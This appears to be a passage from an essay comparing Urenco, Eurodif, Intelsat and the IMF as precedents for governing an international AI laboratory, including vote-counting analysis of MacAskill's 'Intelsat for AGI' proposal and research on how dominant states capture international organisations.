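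Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. By the standard formula, a plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent of uranium-235 in its waste needs roughly 5,400 units to make enough material for one bomb. American nuclear power stations, with a capacity of nearly 100 gigawatts, need about 15 million units a year, according to Power Magazine, so one large reactor of about a gigawatt needs about 150,000. A plant built to supply one such reactor could instead make material for more than 25 bombs a year, although its operators would have to rearrange the cascades or pass the uranium through them several times.

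The 1946 consultants had thought that inspection alone could not solve this problem. Joint ownership makes it harder to switch from fuel to bombs, because foreign partners and staff would notice and could object. The expert group still worried about "breakout", in which the host country expels the foreign staff and runs the plant alone.

### Why regional centres never opened

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, while the oil crisis was leading governments to expect a rapid spread of reactors. From 1975 to 1977 the IAEA studied whether neighbouring countries could pool resources in regional fuel-cycle centres. It looked mainly at reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel and is the other civilian route to a bomb besides enrichment. The IAEA found the centres technically sound, but foresaw problems with sharing technology, guarding the material and preventing the host from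 obstructing its partners. Three more international studies and a United Nations conference in 1987 also failed to produce a centre.

The IAEA experts say these efforts failed mainly because governments could not agree on what non-proliferation promises a country should make before it could take part. Some countries planned to reuse plutonium and feared that suppliers would cut them off, while others had no such plans. Then reactor building slowed in much of the developed world, and the problem seemed less urgent.

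Countries also had ordinary reasons to want their own plants, including independence, prestige, new industrial skills and the hope of selling enrichment abroad. Suppliers had let some of them down before. A fuel guarantee addresses the fear of being cut off, but it does little for a government that wants its own enrichment industry.

International law supports such governments. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. This right was part of a bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology and negotiate on disarmament. The expert group concluded that reserving enrichment for joint plants would change this bargain. Countries without weapons would probably accept such a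 rule only if it applied to everyone and the nuclear powers took further steps to disarm.

No comparable treaty gives countries a right to build advanced AI, so the founders of an exclusive laboratory would not have to take such a right away. They would still face the same complaint if a few countries kept their own projects while asking everyone else to give theirs up.

The expert group, led by the former IAEA official Bruno Pellaud, worked from August 2004 to February 2005. In *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, Glaser (2009) attributes the renewed debate of those years largely to the risk that more countries would acquire sensitive plants. Pellaud's group suggested voluntary steps, such as better supply contracts, IAEA guarantees and joint ownership of existing and new plants, but its members disagreed about whether joint arrangements were desirable or feasible.

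The group also found that the market already supplied most customers well. One Finnish power station had bought uranium from seven countries and enrichment from three companies within two years. The group left open how much enrichment research a country may still do if it gives up building enrichment plants. An AI treaty would face a similar question.

One of the two modest schemes that opened was the International Uranium Enrichment Centre, which Russia and Kazakhstan founded in 2007 at Angarsk in Siberia. Armenia and Ukraine later took shares. Shareholders can buy enrichment services, but Russia holds the majority and does not show them the centrifuge technology. Russia and Ukraine have been at war since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

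The other scheme is the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2017 and received its uranium two years later. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A country that meets the IAEA's conditions can buy from it if its normal supply breaks down for non-commercial reasons. The bank makes a national enrichment plant less necessary, but buyers don't have to renounce enrichment.

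### The Treaty of Almelo

By the late 1960s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each investing heavily in centrifuges. Each could have built a plant for its own power stations, but the fuel would have been too expensive, so they decided to share the costs and sell enrichment to other countries. Their ministers signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it took effect in July 1971.

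Joint ownership also solved a political problem, because a German enrichment plant was a sensitive idea only 25 years after the Second World War. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation, the partners decided to put the German pilot plant in the Netherlands for political reasons. West Germany could then enter the business through a plant owned jointly with the Dutch and run by an international team.

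The treaty, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), keeps political supervision apart from business. Each government sends one representative to a Joint Committee, which decides everything unanimously. The committee rules on:

- safeguards and secrecy;
- exports of equipment and enriched uranium;
- licences for anyone outside the three countries;
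- changes in who takes part in the joint companies;
- the sites of major plants.

It can also give the companies binding orders on these matters. Managers run the business, and the IAEA experts found that this division of roles had never disrupted operations. Each government can block an export it thinks dangerous, even when the other two would profit from it.

In return, members may not use centrifuges to enrich uranium commercially except through the partnership. A member that wants to start a new commercial research programme on centrifuges must first offer it to the joint company. If the company does not accept within four months, the member may do the work itself but must then offer the company the results on reasonable terms. A similar rule could suit a network of AI laboratories, since members could pursue ideas that the centre had rejected without keeping the discoveries to themselves.

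The treaty also protects members as customers by requiring the joint company to try to meet every order from the three countries. If an order requires new capacity and the other partners won't pay for it, the company must still fill the order as long as the country concerned covers the shortfall.

Urenco may not produce weapon-grade uranium for weapons, and its member countries may not help any country without nuclear weapons to get them. But the treaty did not stop Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, from making material for them elsewhere. A ban that left one international laboratory as the only route to advanced AI could not allow a member to develop it elsewhere.

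### Secrecy and the Khan theft

Each government names an agency to protect secrets on its territory, and all three must meet agreed minimum standards. To visit a restricted area in a partner country, a person needs clearance from their own country and written accreditation stating how long the visit may last and the highest level of secret they may see. A country can't lower the classification of material it receives from a partner without that partner's consent.

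If a secret leaks, the country where the leak happened must tell the partner that supplied the secret, or the Joint Committee if the secret came from joint work. That country alone investigates and prosecutes, under its own law. The other partners may offer evidence, and the investigating country must tell them the outcome.

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he translated German documents about an advanced centrifuge while at Almelo. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of European suppliers.

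Khan's laboratory enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, which the country tested in 1998. His network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and he confessed on Pakistani television in 2004. A Dutch court had convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

The failure began with lax supervision in the Netherlands, but the partnership widened the damage by making Germany's secrets depend on checks at a Dutch subcontractor. Without the partnership, the German documents would presumably not have been in a Dutch plant. However, one theft can't show that joint projects leak more than national ones. Soviet spies stole bomb designs from the Manhattan Project, which the MAGIC paper cites as a well-kept secret.

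Urenco kept part of its advantage because the designs Khan took were early ones. In 2005 the IAEA experts wrote that documents on early centrifuges had become much easier to find, but that nobody could reproduce some twenty years of later development in a few years. Khan also needed years to turn the drawings into working machines. Such a delay would not protect a laboratory whose model weights were stolen.

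### From three national companies to one

Urenco's members originally planned to develop a single centrifuge together, but they had already spent so much on their own designs that in 1974 they agreed to let each country continue with its own. They also planned to own each plant in equal shares, but disagreed about when to build and how to sell. By the mid-1970s the host country was paying two thirds of the cost of a new plant, and later it paid 90 per cent. Through the late 1970s and the 1980s Urenco was in practice three national companies working in partnership.

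A 1993 restructuring brought the group under one management. By 2005, according to the IAEA report, plant design was concentrated in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands, and research and development in Germany. Any member may leave the treaty on a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy and safeguards continue until the members agree on replacements. A departing country could probably keep running the plant on its territory, but it would find it much harder to make new centrifuges or improve them, because the other partners have those skills.

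An AI laboratory could copy this division of labour by placing its chip supply, research staff and data centres in different member countries. This would do less to restrain a departing member that already had a finished model and enough computers to run it, because the model could help with the work that its partners used to do.

Urenco's ownership is still split among the three countries, with the British and Dutch governments each holding a third of the shares and the German utilities E.ON and RWE sharing the remaining third, according to Urenco's *Governance*. The Joint Committee still supervises exports, secrecy, transfers of technology and changes in ownership.

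### Black-box plants abroad

Urenco's fourth plant, in New Mexico, showed that the partners could expand abroad without giving up control of the technology. The three governments signed the Treaty of Washington with the United States in 1992, and it applied the Almelo conditions to classified information sent there. France accepted similar rules in the Treaty of Cardiff in 2005 so that its state-controlled nuclear company, Areva (now Orano), could use Urenco's technology. Urenco and Orano each own half of the Enrichment Technology Company, which develops and makes the centrifuges.

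The company supplies the centrifuges as sealed "black boxes", so staff at a plant can run them without learning how to build them. The host gets the enrichment capacity, while only a small number of cleared people have access to the designs. An AI laboratory could similarly let companies send questions to a model running on the laboratory's computers without giving them the weights.

Inspectors can also check enrichment plants without learning how the centrifuges work. The IAEA describes short-notice visits to centrifuge halls in which inspectors measure radiation and sample trace particles, which reveal enrichment above the declared level. Continuous verification could cost less than a thousandth as much as the enrichment itself. Inspectors of AI data centres would have no comparable physical trace to look for.

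### Profits and market share

Urenco has become profitable, earning €248.5 million on revenue of €2.1 billion in 2025, according to its *Full year 2025 audited financial results* (2026). It paid its shareholders €300 million in dividends, or €100 million for each national third, according to its *2025 Annual Results Presentation* (2026). Its four plants could perform 17.2 million separative work units a year, and it earned about half of its revenue in North America.

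Urenco had a weaker first half of 2026, with revenue of €645.4 million and net income of €12.9 million. It attributes the fall in revenue largely to the timing of deliveries. Its order book rose from €21.3 billion to €27.3 billion in the same six months, partly because power companies expect more demand from AI data centres, according to Urenco's *Half year 2026 unaudited financial results* (2026).

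Urenco earns these profits in a competitive market. In September 2025 an official of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, claimed nearly 40 per cent of the world market, as quoted in Arab Times' *Russia remains world leader in uranium enrichment*. Urenco says it has the largest capacity in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that its American plant makes enough for about a third of American demand. World capacity was a little over 60 million units by industry counts from the early 2020s, which would give Urenco between a quarter and a third. China and France also enrich uranium on a large scale.

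Competition is also pushing Urenco to enrich uranium to levels closer to those used in weapons. Its plants long made fuel enriched to up to 5 per cent, and the American plant now sells uranium enriched to up to 10 per cent. Urenco plans to produce fuel enriched to up to 20 per cent in Britain from 2031, for new kinds of reactor. The treaty permits this because it bans only weapon-grade uranium made for weapons.

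### Iran's share in Eurodif

Eurodif, founded in the 1970s, used a different model. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran financed one plant in France, and each was to receive enriched uranium in proportion to its investment. Only France had the technology, so the other partners could not copy the plant or take it over, but they depended on France for delivery.

Iran invested under the shah and lent France $1 billion as part of the arrangement. After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled much of its nuclear programme and asked for its money back. It later wanted enriched uranium, but France would not deliver any during their dispute in the 1980s. The two countries settled the loan dispute in 1991, and Iran kept its shareholding. Iranian officials have since cited the episode as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

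The IAEA experts give a more commercial account, in which Iran, like Italy, had bought a larger share than its shrinking nuclear plans could use and got most of its initial investment back. That is true of Iran's first decision to withdraw, but it doesn't resolve the later complaint. Owning part of the plant gave Iran a claim to money, which France eventually paid, but did not guarantee fuel once relations between the two governments had broken down.

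When the old French process became uncompetitive and Eurodif's plant needed new technology, the partners could vote on the broad decision but could not see the detailed assessment of the technical risks. They had to rely on the host's confidential judgement. Member countries without experts inside an AI laboratory would similarly have to rely on the laboratory's assurance that the next model was safe.

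| Arrangement | Who holds the technology | What partners receive |
|---|---|---|
| Urenco | The partners, under joint supervision | Enriched uranium, profits and access to the technology |
| Eurodif | France | Enriched uranium in proportion to investment |
| Angarsk centre | Russia | Shares and the right to buy enrichment |
| IAEA fuel bank | None involved | Emergency purchases, without owning a plant |

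The IAEA experts thought Urenco's model suited partners that already had their own technology, and Eurodif's suited those that did not. A worldwide AI laboratory would have both kinds of member. The United States and China already know how to train frontier models, while most other countries would depend on whatever the laboratory chose to supply.

### What Urenco's success depended on

Urenco is good evidence that a few states can own a dangerous technology together, keep political control of it and make money. The three partners were military allies, which made this much easier. They also started from similar positions, since each had a centrifuge programme to contribute. None was trying to use enrichment to gain power over the others. The Soviet Union, the rival they all feared, had its own enrichment plants and no part in Urenco.

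Urenco's example therefore doesn't show that the United States and China would accept a common AI laboratory. It is more relevant to a coalition project among allies, such as MacAskill's. But Urenco's three partners took more than twenty years to bring their national companies under one management, and developers of frontier AI may not have that long.

Urenco never had a monopoly. Its members reserved the commercial use of centrifuges for the partnership only within their own countries, and customers could always buy enrichment elsewhere. When Urenco and Areva agreed to share a centrifuge maker, the European Commission approved the deal on condition that the two companies remain competitors in enrichment. An exclusive AI laboratory would instead need a legal exemption from competition rules for as long as the ban on other developers lasted.

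## Who would decide: membership, votes and the Intelsat model

Urenco's three governments decide every political question unanimously. An exclusive laboratory would have at least nine members and perhaps nearly two hundred, and under the same rule any one of them could stop its work. Its founders would need a different voting rule and would have to decide who gets a vote.

The United Nations General Assembly gives each state one vote, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. Weighted voting gives members votes based on something else, usually how much they pay in or how much they use the service. A veto lets a particular member block a decision alone, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. A supermajority rule can have a similar effect, because if a decision needs two thirds of the votes, any member with more than a third can block it. Governments can also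 combine these methods, for example by requiring two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the countries.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens without a decision. A member with a veto can block a training run if the laboratory must vote to start it, or keep the run going if the laboratory must vote to stop it.

Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rules for MAGIC. MacAskill gives detailed ones for his Intelsat for AGI and took much of the design from Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization.

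### Intelsat's first rules

President Kennedy promised Congress a global satellite communications system in the same 1961 speech in which he proposed the moon landing. The United States trailed the Soviet Union in the space race but led in communications satellites. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that the US government wanted to win over developing countries and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, as a private company. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

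Within a month the government decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks, because it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and poorer countries to insist on one state, one vote. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, and the Americans brought in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The agreement opened for signature in August 1964, two years after Congress acted. Intelsat launched its first satellite the following April and had global coverage by 1969.

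The 1964 text, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each country's representative a quota that set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The negotiators estimated future use from long-distance telephone traffic. Comsat, which represented the United States, received 61 of the 100 points. Britain had 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and all fifteen European members together 30.5. (MacAskill and Hadshar give the American figure as 60.1, but the quotas add up to 100 only with 61.)

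Comsat had enough votes to make ordinary decisions alone. Decisions on fourteen listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member held. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so Comsat also needed some European votes. For decisions on the first satellites and basic global coverage, the margin fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within sixty days. The Europeans could delay those decisions for two months, but they couldn't stop them if Canada, Australia and Japan voted with Comsat. In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously.

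The quotas shrank as new members joined, but the agreement limited newcomers to 17 points in total. Comsat's quota could therefore never fall below about 50.6 points, and nothing could pass against its wishes.

Comsat, which cast the American votes, also managed the system. It recommended the designs, chose most contractors and operated the satellites, but it had to follow the committee's policies and get its approval for contracts above $500,000. Members shared the inventions. When bids were about equally good, the committee tried to spread contracts among members according to their quotas.

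In exchange for early control, the Americans promised to negotiate permanent rules later. All sides expected the American technological lead to shrink by then, which would strengthen the Europeans' position. The Americans accepted this because the early choices mattered most to them. They got a system of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and need simpler ground stations than the lower satellites AT&T had planned.

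### The permanent rules and the end of the monopoly

The permanent agreement took much longer. Talks began in February 1969, governments settled the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, three years after the target date.

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) set up an assembly of governments and a separate meeting of the organisation's owners, usually national telephone bodies. Each member of either body had one vote, and important decisions needed a two-thirds majority. A Board of Governors with weighted votes ran the business.

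Each owner's share followed its use of the satellites, so a country that used them more had to invest more and gained more votes on the board. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much their country used the system. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. A country with 40 per cent could therefore block a decision only if at least three other governors also withheld their support.

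The board was meant to have about twenty governors, so small countries needed other ways to get a seat. They could pool their shares to reach the minimum required for one. Up to five regional groups of at least five small owners could also have a governor each, however little they had invested.

Comsat kept its management job under a temporary contract that ended in 1979. Its share of Intelsat fell as other countries made more use of the satellites. By 1996 it held 19 per cent, still the largest share, according to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress.

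Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, though its permanent treaty did not give it an exclusive right. Members planning a rival international system had to consult the assembly, which could only make recommendations. The near-monopoly depended heavily on American rockets. From 1965 the United States banned launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat, and Europe did not develop its own launcher, Ariane, until 1979. A European regional system opened in 1982, and in 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete. Fibre-optic cables then took much of the telephone traffic.

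Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service. When competition forced it to lower prices in rich countries, it had to lower them in poor ones too, and the rich countries lost interest in supporting it. An American law of 2000 called for Intelsat's full privatization, as GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) records. The United States no longer had close to a majority of the votes, but Intelsat could not do without the American market. According to a US Senate report on the bill, Congress would withhold direct access to that market until Intelsat complied. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

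### MacAskill's design

Intelsat for AGI would have nine founders. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips.

Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join later. It could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a reduced price in return for supplying chip factories. China would not be a founder either, because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. Other countries and large companies could also buy in.

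The votes would follow equity, which he divides as follows:

- 52 per cent for the United States;
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together;
- 10 per cent for countries in good standing, meaning non-members that stop training frontier models;
- 23 per cent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

Half of the good-standing portion would be divided equally among countries and the other half by population. Its holders would also receive returns on it. Only countries could vote. A board of governors would include every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment.

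Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold on its own. Major decisions would include the goals and limits the developers train into a model, the release of weights, and deployment. These would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

In a footnote to the Forethought note, MacAskill acknowledges that these shares underrepresent most of the world's people, but he doubts that the United States would accept less. He has also become more hesitant about having an international project at all, because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the alignment problem.

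### Counting the votes

If all 100 points carried votes, a major decision would need two thirds, or 66.7 votes. The United States would have 52 and the other eight founders 15. Together the nine founders would have 67, enough to pass any major decision against all the other members.

But points that companies or individuals buy carry no votes, so their purchases raise the American share of the vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 points would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5 per cent. It could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone.

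MacAskill doesn't make clear whether the good-standing points carry votes either. He counts influence over decisions as a benefit that only members get, which suggests that the points don't.

| Who buys the 23 points | Do good-standing points vote? | Points that vote | US share | Extra points the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of them | Yes | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Countries buy 10, companies 13 | Yes | 87 | 59.8% | 6 |
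| Companies buy all of them | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Countries buy all of them | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Companies buy all of them | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

If good-standing points carry votes, the United States would lose its two-thirds share once other countries bought more than one of the 23 points for sale. If they don't, other countries would have to buy more than eleven. The points would be sold in stages, so unless the treaty counted unsold points in the total, the United States would start with more than two thirds of the votes, just when the project was choosing a developer and writing its first rules for the model.

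The founders' rule would then be the only check on the United States in a vote. Each founder would count equally, New Zealand as much as Japan, and six of the nine would have to agree to a major decision. The United States would therefore need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision.

### What the draft treaty leaves out

MacAskill meant the draft treaty in the Forethought note's appendix to spell out the same plan, but it leaves out the founders' rule. Major decisions under the treaty need only two thirds of the votes, so the United States could make every decision alone if companies bought the available equity. The omission is probably an oversight, since the main text presents the rule as a real constraint on American power.

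The draft also has a longer list of major decisions, adding the choice of company to develop AGI, the transfer of intellectual property to companies, the exclusion of a willing applicant, the good standing of non-members, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty. If the United States held two thirds of the votes, it could therefore amend the treaty. Under Intelsat's permanent rules, an amendment needed ratification by two thirds of governments holding two thirds of the shares, or by 85 per cent of governments whatever their shares.

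Restoring the founders' rule would still leave a problem with enforcement. If the United States broke the agreement, the other members would have at most 48 of the 100 votes, short of the two thirds needed to act against it. Intelsat's permanent agreement handled this better. Its assembly, with one vote per government, could decide by two thirds that any member had broken the rules and treat that member as having left, so at least on paper the other members could have expelled the United States.

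MacAskill's safeguards against an American breach are mostly physical, such as switches that let other founders shut down the data centres. He admits that the United States might not accept them.

The draft also leaves a gap in the project's exclusivity. It does not list approval of outside training runs above 10^27 operations among the major decisions, so the American majority could apparently approve such runs by American companies. With that approval, the companies could keep building very large models, though they would still face the project's checks against automating AI research.

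Intelsat's 1964 rule would close the voting gap by requiring major decisions to receive 12.5 points more than the largest member held. The United States would then always need partners, no matter how many points companies bought. With 77 points voting, it would need half of the 25 points held by others. A treaty could also calculate the majority required for every decision from all 100 points, including unsold ones.

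Like Intelsat, MacAskill's proposal postpones the hardest bargain. His treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The promise to renegotiate had value in 1964 because the parties expected the American lead to shrink. After AGI the lead might grow, and the United States would have less reason to offer better terms. Voting shares would not adjust automatically either, because MacAskill fixes the American share at 52 per cent, whereas Intelsat's shares changed with members' use of the system.

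### MAGIC, the United Nations and legitimacy

Hausenloy and colleagues would open MAGIC to every country partly because developing countries can't control global technology companies by themselves and are likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI. Membership would give them some influence, but without voting rules nobody can tell how much.

Intelsat for AGI would give non-members very little say. If all of them were in good standing, India would hold about 1 per cent of the vote, and it would have no board seat because it had invested nothing. Letting countries pool their shares to get a seat, as Intelsat did, would be an easy improvement. The nine founders have about 9 per cent of the world's people and would hold 67 per cent of the equity. Other countries would have to accept a ban on their own frontier models that they had almost no part in writing, which may make them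 less willing to obey it.

MacAskill concedes that a body led by the United Nations would have a better claim to speak for everyone. But giving each state one vote would represent people unequally. The 129 smallest UN members make up two thirds of the membership but have only about 8 per cent of the world's population. They could outvote the countries that were paying for the laboratory and had handed over their best models.

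A compromise could follow Intelsat's permanent structure. All signatories would have one vote each on the limit for outside developers, changes to the treaty and expulsions, while a smaller board with weighted votes would decide budgets and contracts. This would give small countries a say over the ban without requiring them to manage a research programme.

### Speed, and whether China would join

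MacAskill favours a small group partly because it could agree quickly. Intelsat's history supports this, since a few allies set it up in two years and a larger membership took four to revise it. He wants the other democracies to form a coalition before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat, so that they can ask for more. They have more leverage than in 1964, when the United States did not depend on its allies' technology. Today it depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Stronger partners might also hold out longer before agreeing.

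A small membership alone doesn't guarantee agreement. The UN commission that considered the Baruch Plan had only twelve members, but they included the United States and the Soviet Union, which disagreed. Intelsat's founders were allies, and they could leave out the Soviet Union because it was behind in communications satellites and had little need for international ones. The rival system it set up in 1971, Intersputnik, stayed tiny. If China were left out of an AI laboratory, its own project would be far larger and perhaps only months behind.

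MacAskill would let China join later as an investor, but on poor terms. If China bought all 23 points for sale, it would be the second-largest shareholder by a wide margin. Even if every country in good standing voted with it, they would together have 33 votes, just short of the number needed to block a major decision. China would gain a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips, but would have to give up its own frontier models for a minority stake in an American-led project.

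MAGIC could offer China more, since China might lead the project jointly with the United States. If the Security Council controlled a UN-led laboratory, China could have a veto, as could the United States, Russia, Britain and France. MacAskill prefers his own plan partly because of the risk of stalemate under that arrangement. He also thinks a UN-led project would require more concessions to authoritarian countries.

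Deadlock over whether to train a more dangerous model would be tolerable, because the laboratory would wait, but deadlock over whether to act against a secret project in one of the five countries would be much worse. The founders could allow vetoes over training runs but not over enforcement, much as Baruch wanted for atomic violations in 1946. The Soviet Union rejected that arrangement, and today both Washington and Beijing would have to accept a similar one.

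## How dominant members capture international organizations

An organisation is captured when one or a few members control its decisions beyond what its rules intend. A powerful member can often get its way without using its votes. Openly weighted voting isn't capture, however unequal the weights. Comsat held most of Intelsat's votes in 1964, and MacAskill would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity in his project, but governments could see both figures before deciding whether to sign.

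The distinction is less clear when the strongest member helps write the voting formula. Intelsat's negotiators based the first votes on telephone traffic and, according to Forethought, included domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, so calls from the American mainland to Hawaii or Puerto Rico raised the American share. Custom can also blur the distinction. Every permanent head of the World Bank, which finances development, has so far been American, and every permanent head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, has been European, though no rule requires either.

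### Six channels of influence

A dominant member's most obvious source of influence is the budget. In 2011 the United States stopped paying UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, after the agency admitted Palestine. UNESCO lost 22 per cent of its regular income, but Palestine remained a member.

Senior appointments give a member influence that lasts for years. By 2006, every executive director of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had been American (Kuziemko and Werker 2006, *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*).

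Ordinary staff can also serve their own governments while working for an international organization. The UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s relied heavily on experts lent by governments, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the commission's eavesdropping operation for its own purposes. The Security Council replaced the commission that year with one whose inspectors were UN employees.

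The country that hosts an international organization controls its electricity supply and who can enter the country to attend its meetings. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, so the General Assembly had to move its debate from New York to Geneva to hear him.

A member can also threaten to leave or to withhold something the organisation can't replace. Congress, for example, forced Intelsat to privatise by threatening to limit its access to the American market.

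Finally, a rich member can reward or punish the others. In 1990 Yemen voted against using force in Iraq, and the American secretary of state, James Baker, sent Yemen's ambassador a note calling this "the most expensive vote you have ever cast". *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) reports that the United States then cut all of its $70 million in aid to Yemen.

### Paying for votes on the Security Council

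Researchers have studied favours more thoroughly than the other channels because the Security Council provides something close to an experiment. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms and can't stand for immediate re-election. A poor country that wins one of these seats gains a valuable vote for two years and loses it on a known date.

Kuziemko and Werker compared the aid each developing country received while on the UN Security Council with the aid it received at other times between 1946 and 2001. American aid was 59 per cent higher during council service, although the result was only weakly statistically significant. Aid from UN agencies was 8 per cent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

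They then sorted the years by how many New York Times articles mentioned the council. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the quietest third of years and nearly 170 per cent more in the busiest third. The extra money started in the year of a country's election and mostly stopped when its term ended. Of the five largest UN aid agencies, only UNICEF clearly gave more to members in busy years, by 63 per cent.

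This is good evidence that the seat causes the aid. A country campaigns for its seat years in advance and can't know whether a war will break out during its term, so better diplomacy or greater need can't easily explain the gap between quiet and busy years. The size of the effect is less certain. Kuziemko and Werker counted years without aid as one dollar, so a country that went from nothing to a modest grant showed a very large percentage rise. When they dropped those years, the increase in busy years was about 40 per cent. They also had no data on how members voted, and nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money.

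The IMF study by Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland covers 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries were under an IMF programme in 34 per cent of their years on the UN Security Council and in 28 per cent of other years. The gap was 4.2 percentage points after allowing for lasting differences between countries. Members' programmes also seem to have carried fewer conditions, but their loans were no larger. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) found a similar pattern at the World Bank, where members got more projects but not bigger loans.

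Unlike Kuziemko and Werker, Dreher and colleagues found no significantly larger effect in years when the Security Council was in the news. That makes it harder to be sure that the IMF's shareholders were paying for particular votes. Dreher and colleagues prefer the explanation that the shareholders were keeping council members friendly in case an important vote came up.

Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, added the missing votes, collecting 36,550 on 2,530 resolutions proposed between 1946 and 2015. They separated members that voted with the United States all year from those that disagreed at least once.

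| Source of money | Change for members that always voted with the US | Change for members that disagreed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| American aid | +42% | +1% (not significant) |
| IMF loans | +51% | −20% (not significant) |
| World Bank loans | +51% | +16% (not significant) |

The difference between the two groups is statistically significant for American aid and the IMF, but not for the World Bank. The 51 per cent for the IMF needn't contradict the earlier finding about loan size, because the calculation includes years without a loan and so combines the effects of more frequent lending and larger loans.

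But governments choose how to vote, so these figures are weaker evidence of causation than the timing of a council seat. A new president who wants better relations with Washington might vote with the United States and receive more money without any deal. To account for this, the study compares countries with similar voting records in the General Assembly, but it acknowledges that it can't rule out other causes.

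They also suggest that the United States funds its friends openly and uses the IMF and World Bank to support governments it would be embarrassed to fund directly. Bangladesh, which was drifting away from the United States, sat on the council in 1978 and 1979. American aid to Bangladesh fell in 1979, while new IMF commitments rose from zero to $85 million, then to $400 million in 1980.

Single cases like this are easy to fit to a theory. In 2006 Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland cited Tanzania as an example of IMF favours because it signed its first regular loan agreement during its council term and never received the money after it began to diverge from the United States. The 2021 paper uses the same term as an example of direct American aid, which rose from $38 million to $116 million. It plays down the IMF loan as small. The IMF attributed its lending to the oil crisis.

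### The American veto at the IMF

IMF members have votes roughly in proportion to their economic size. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, and Japan and China have about 6 per cent each. Most decisions, including loans, need only a simple majority. But changes to members' capital contributions, which largely determine their votes, need 85 per cent, and so do amendments to the founding treaty. The other members together have about 83.5 per cent, so neither can pass without the United States.

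When the IMF began, the United States had about a third of the votes and amendments needed 80 per cent, so it could block them alone. As its share fell towards 20 per cent in the 1970s, governments agreed to raise the threshold to 85 per cent, which preserved the American veto. A laboratory's founders might similarly agree that a dominant member's share should shrink over time, but that member could then ask for a higher threshold.

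In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double its capital and shift about six percentage points of the shares to emerging economies. Because of the US veto, the change needed approval from Congress, which didn't give it until December 2015. The United States was legally using a published rule, so this was an example of dominance but not capture.

The United States can't veto IMF loans, so its influence over them works differently. Dreher, Lang and colleagues attribute this influence to the IMF's day-to-day workings. The board usually decides by consensus, and managers shape proposals in advance to avoid American opposition. American officials take part in important discussions, which is easier because the headquarters are in Washington. The habit of consensus also affects appointments. In 2000 European governments nominated Caio Koch-Weser, a German official, to lead the IMF. He needed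 only a simple majority, but he withdrew after the United States refused to support him.

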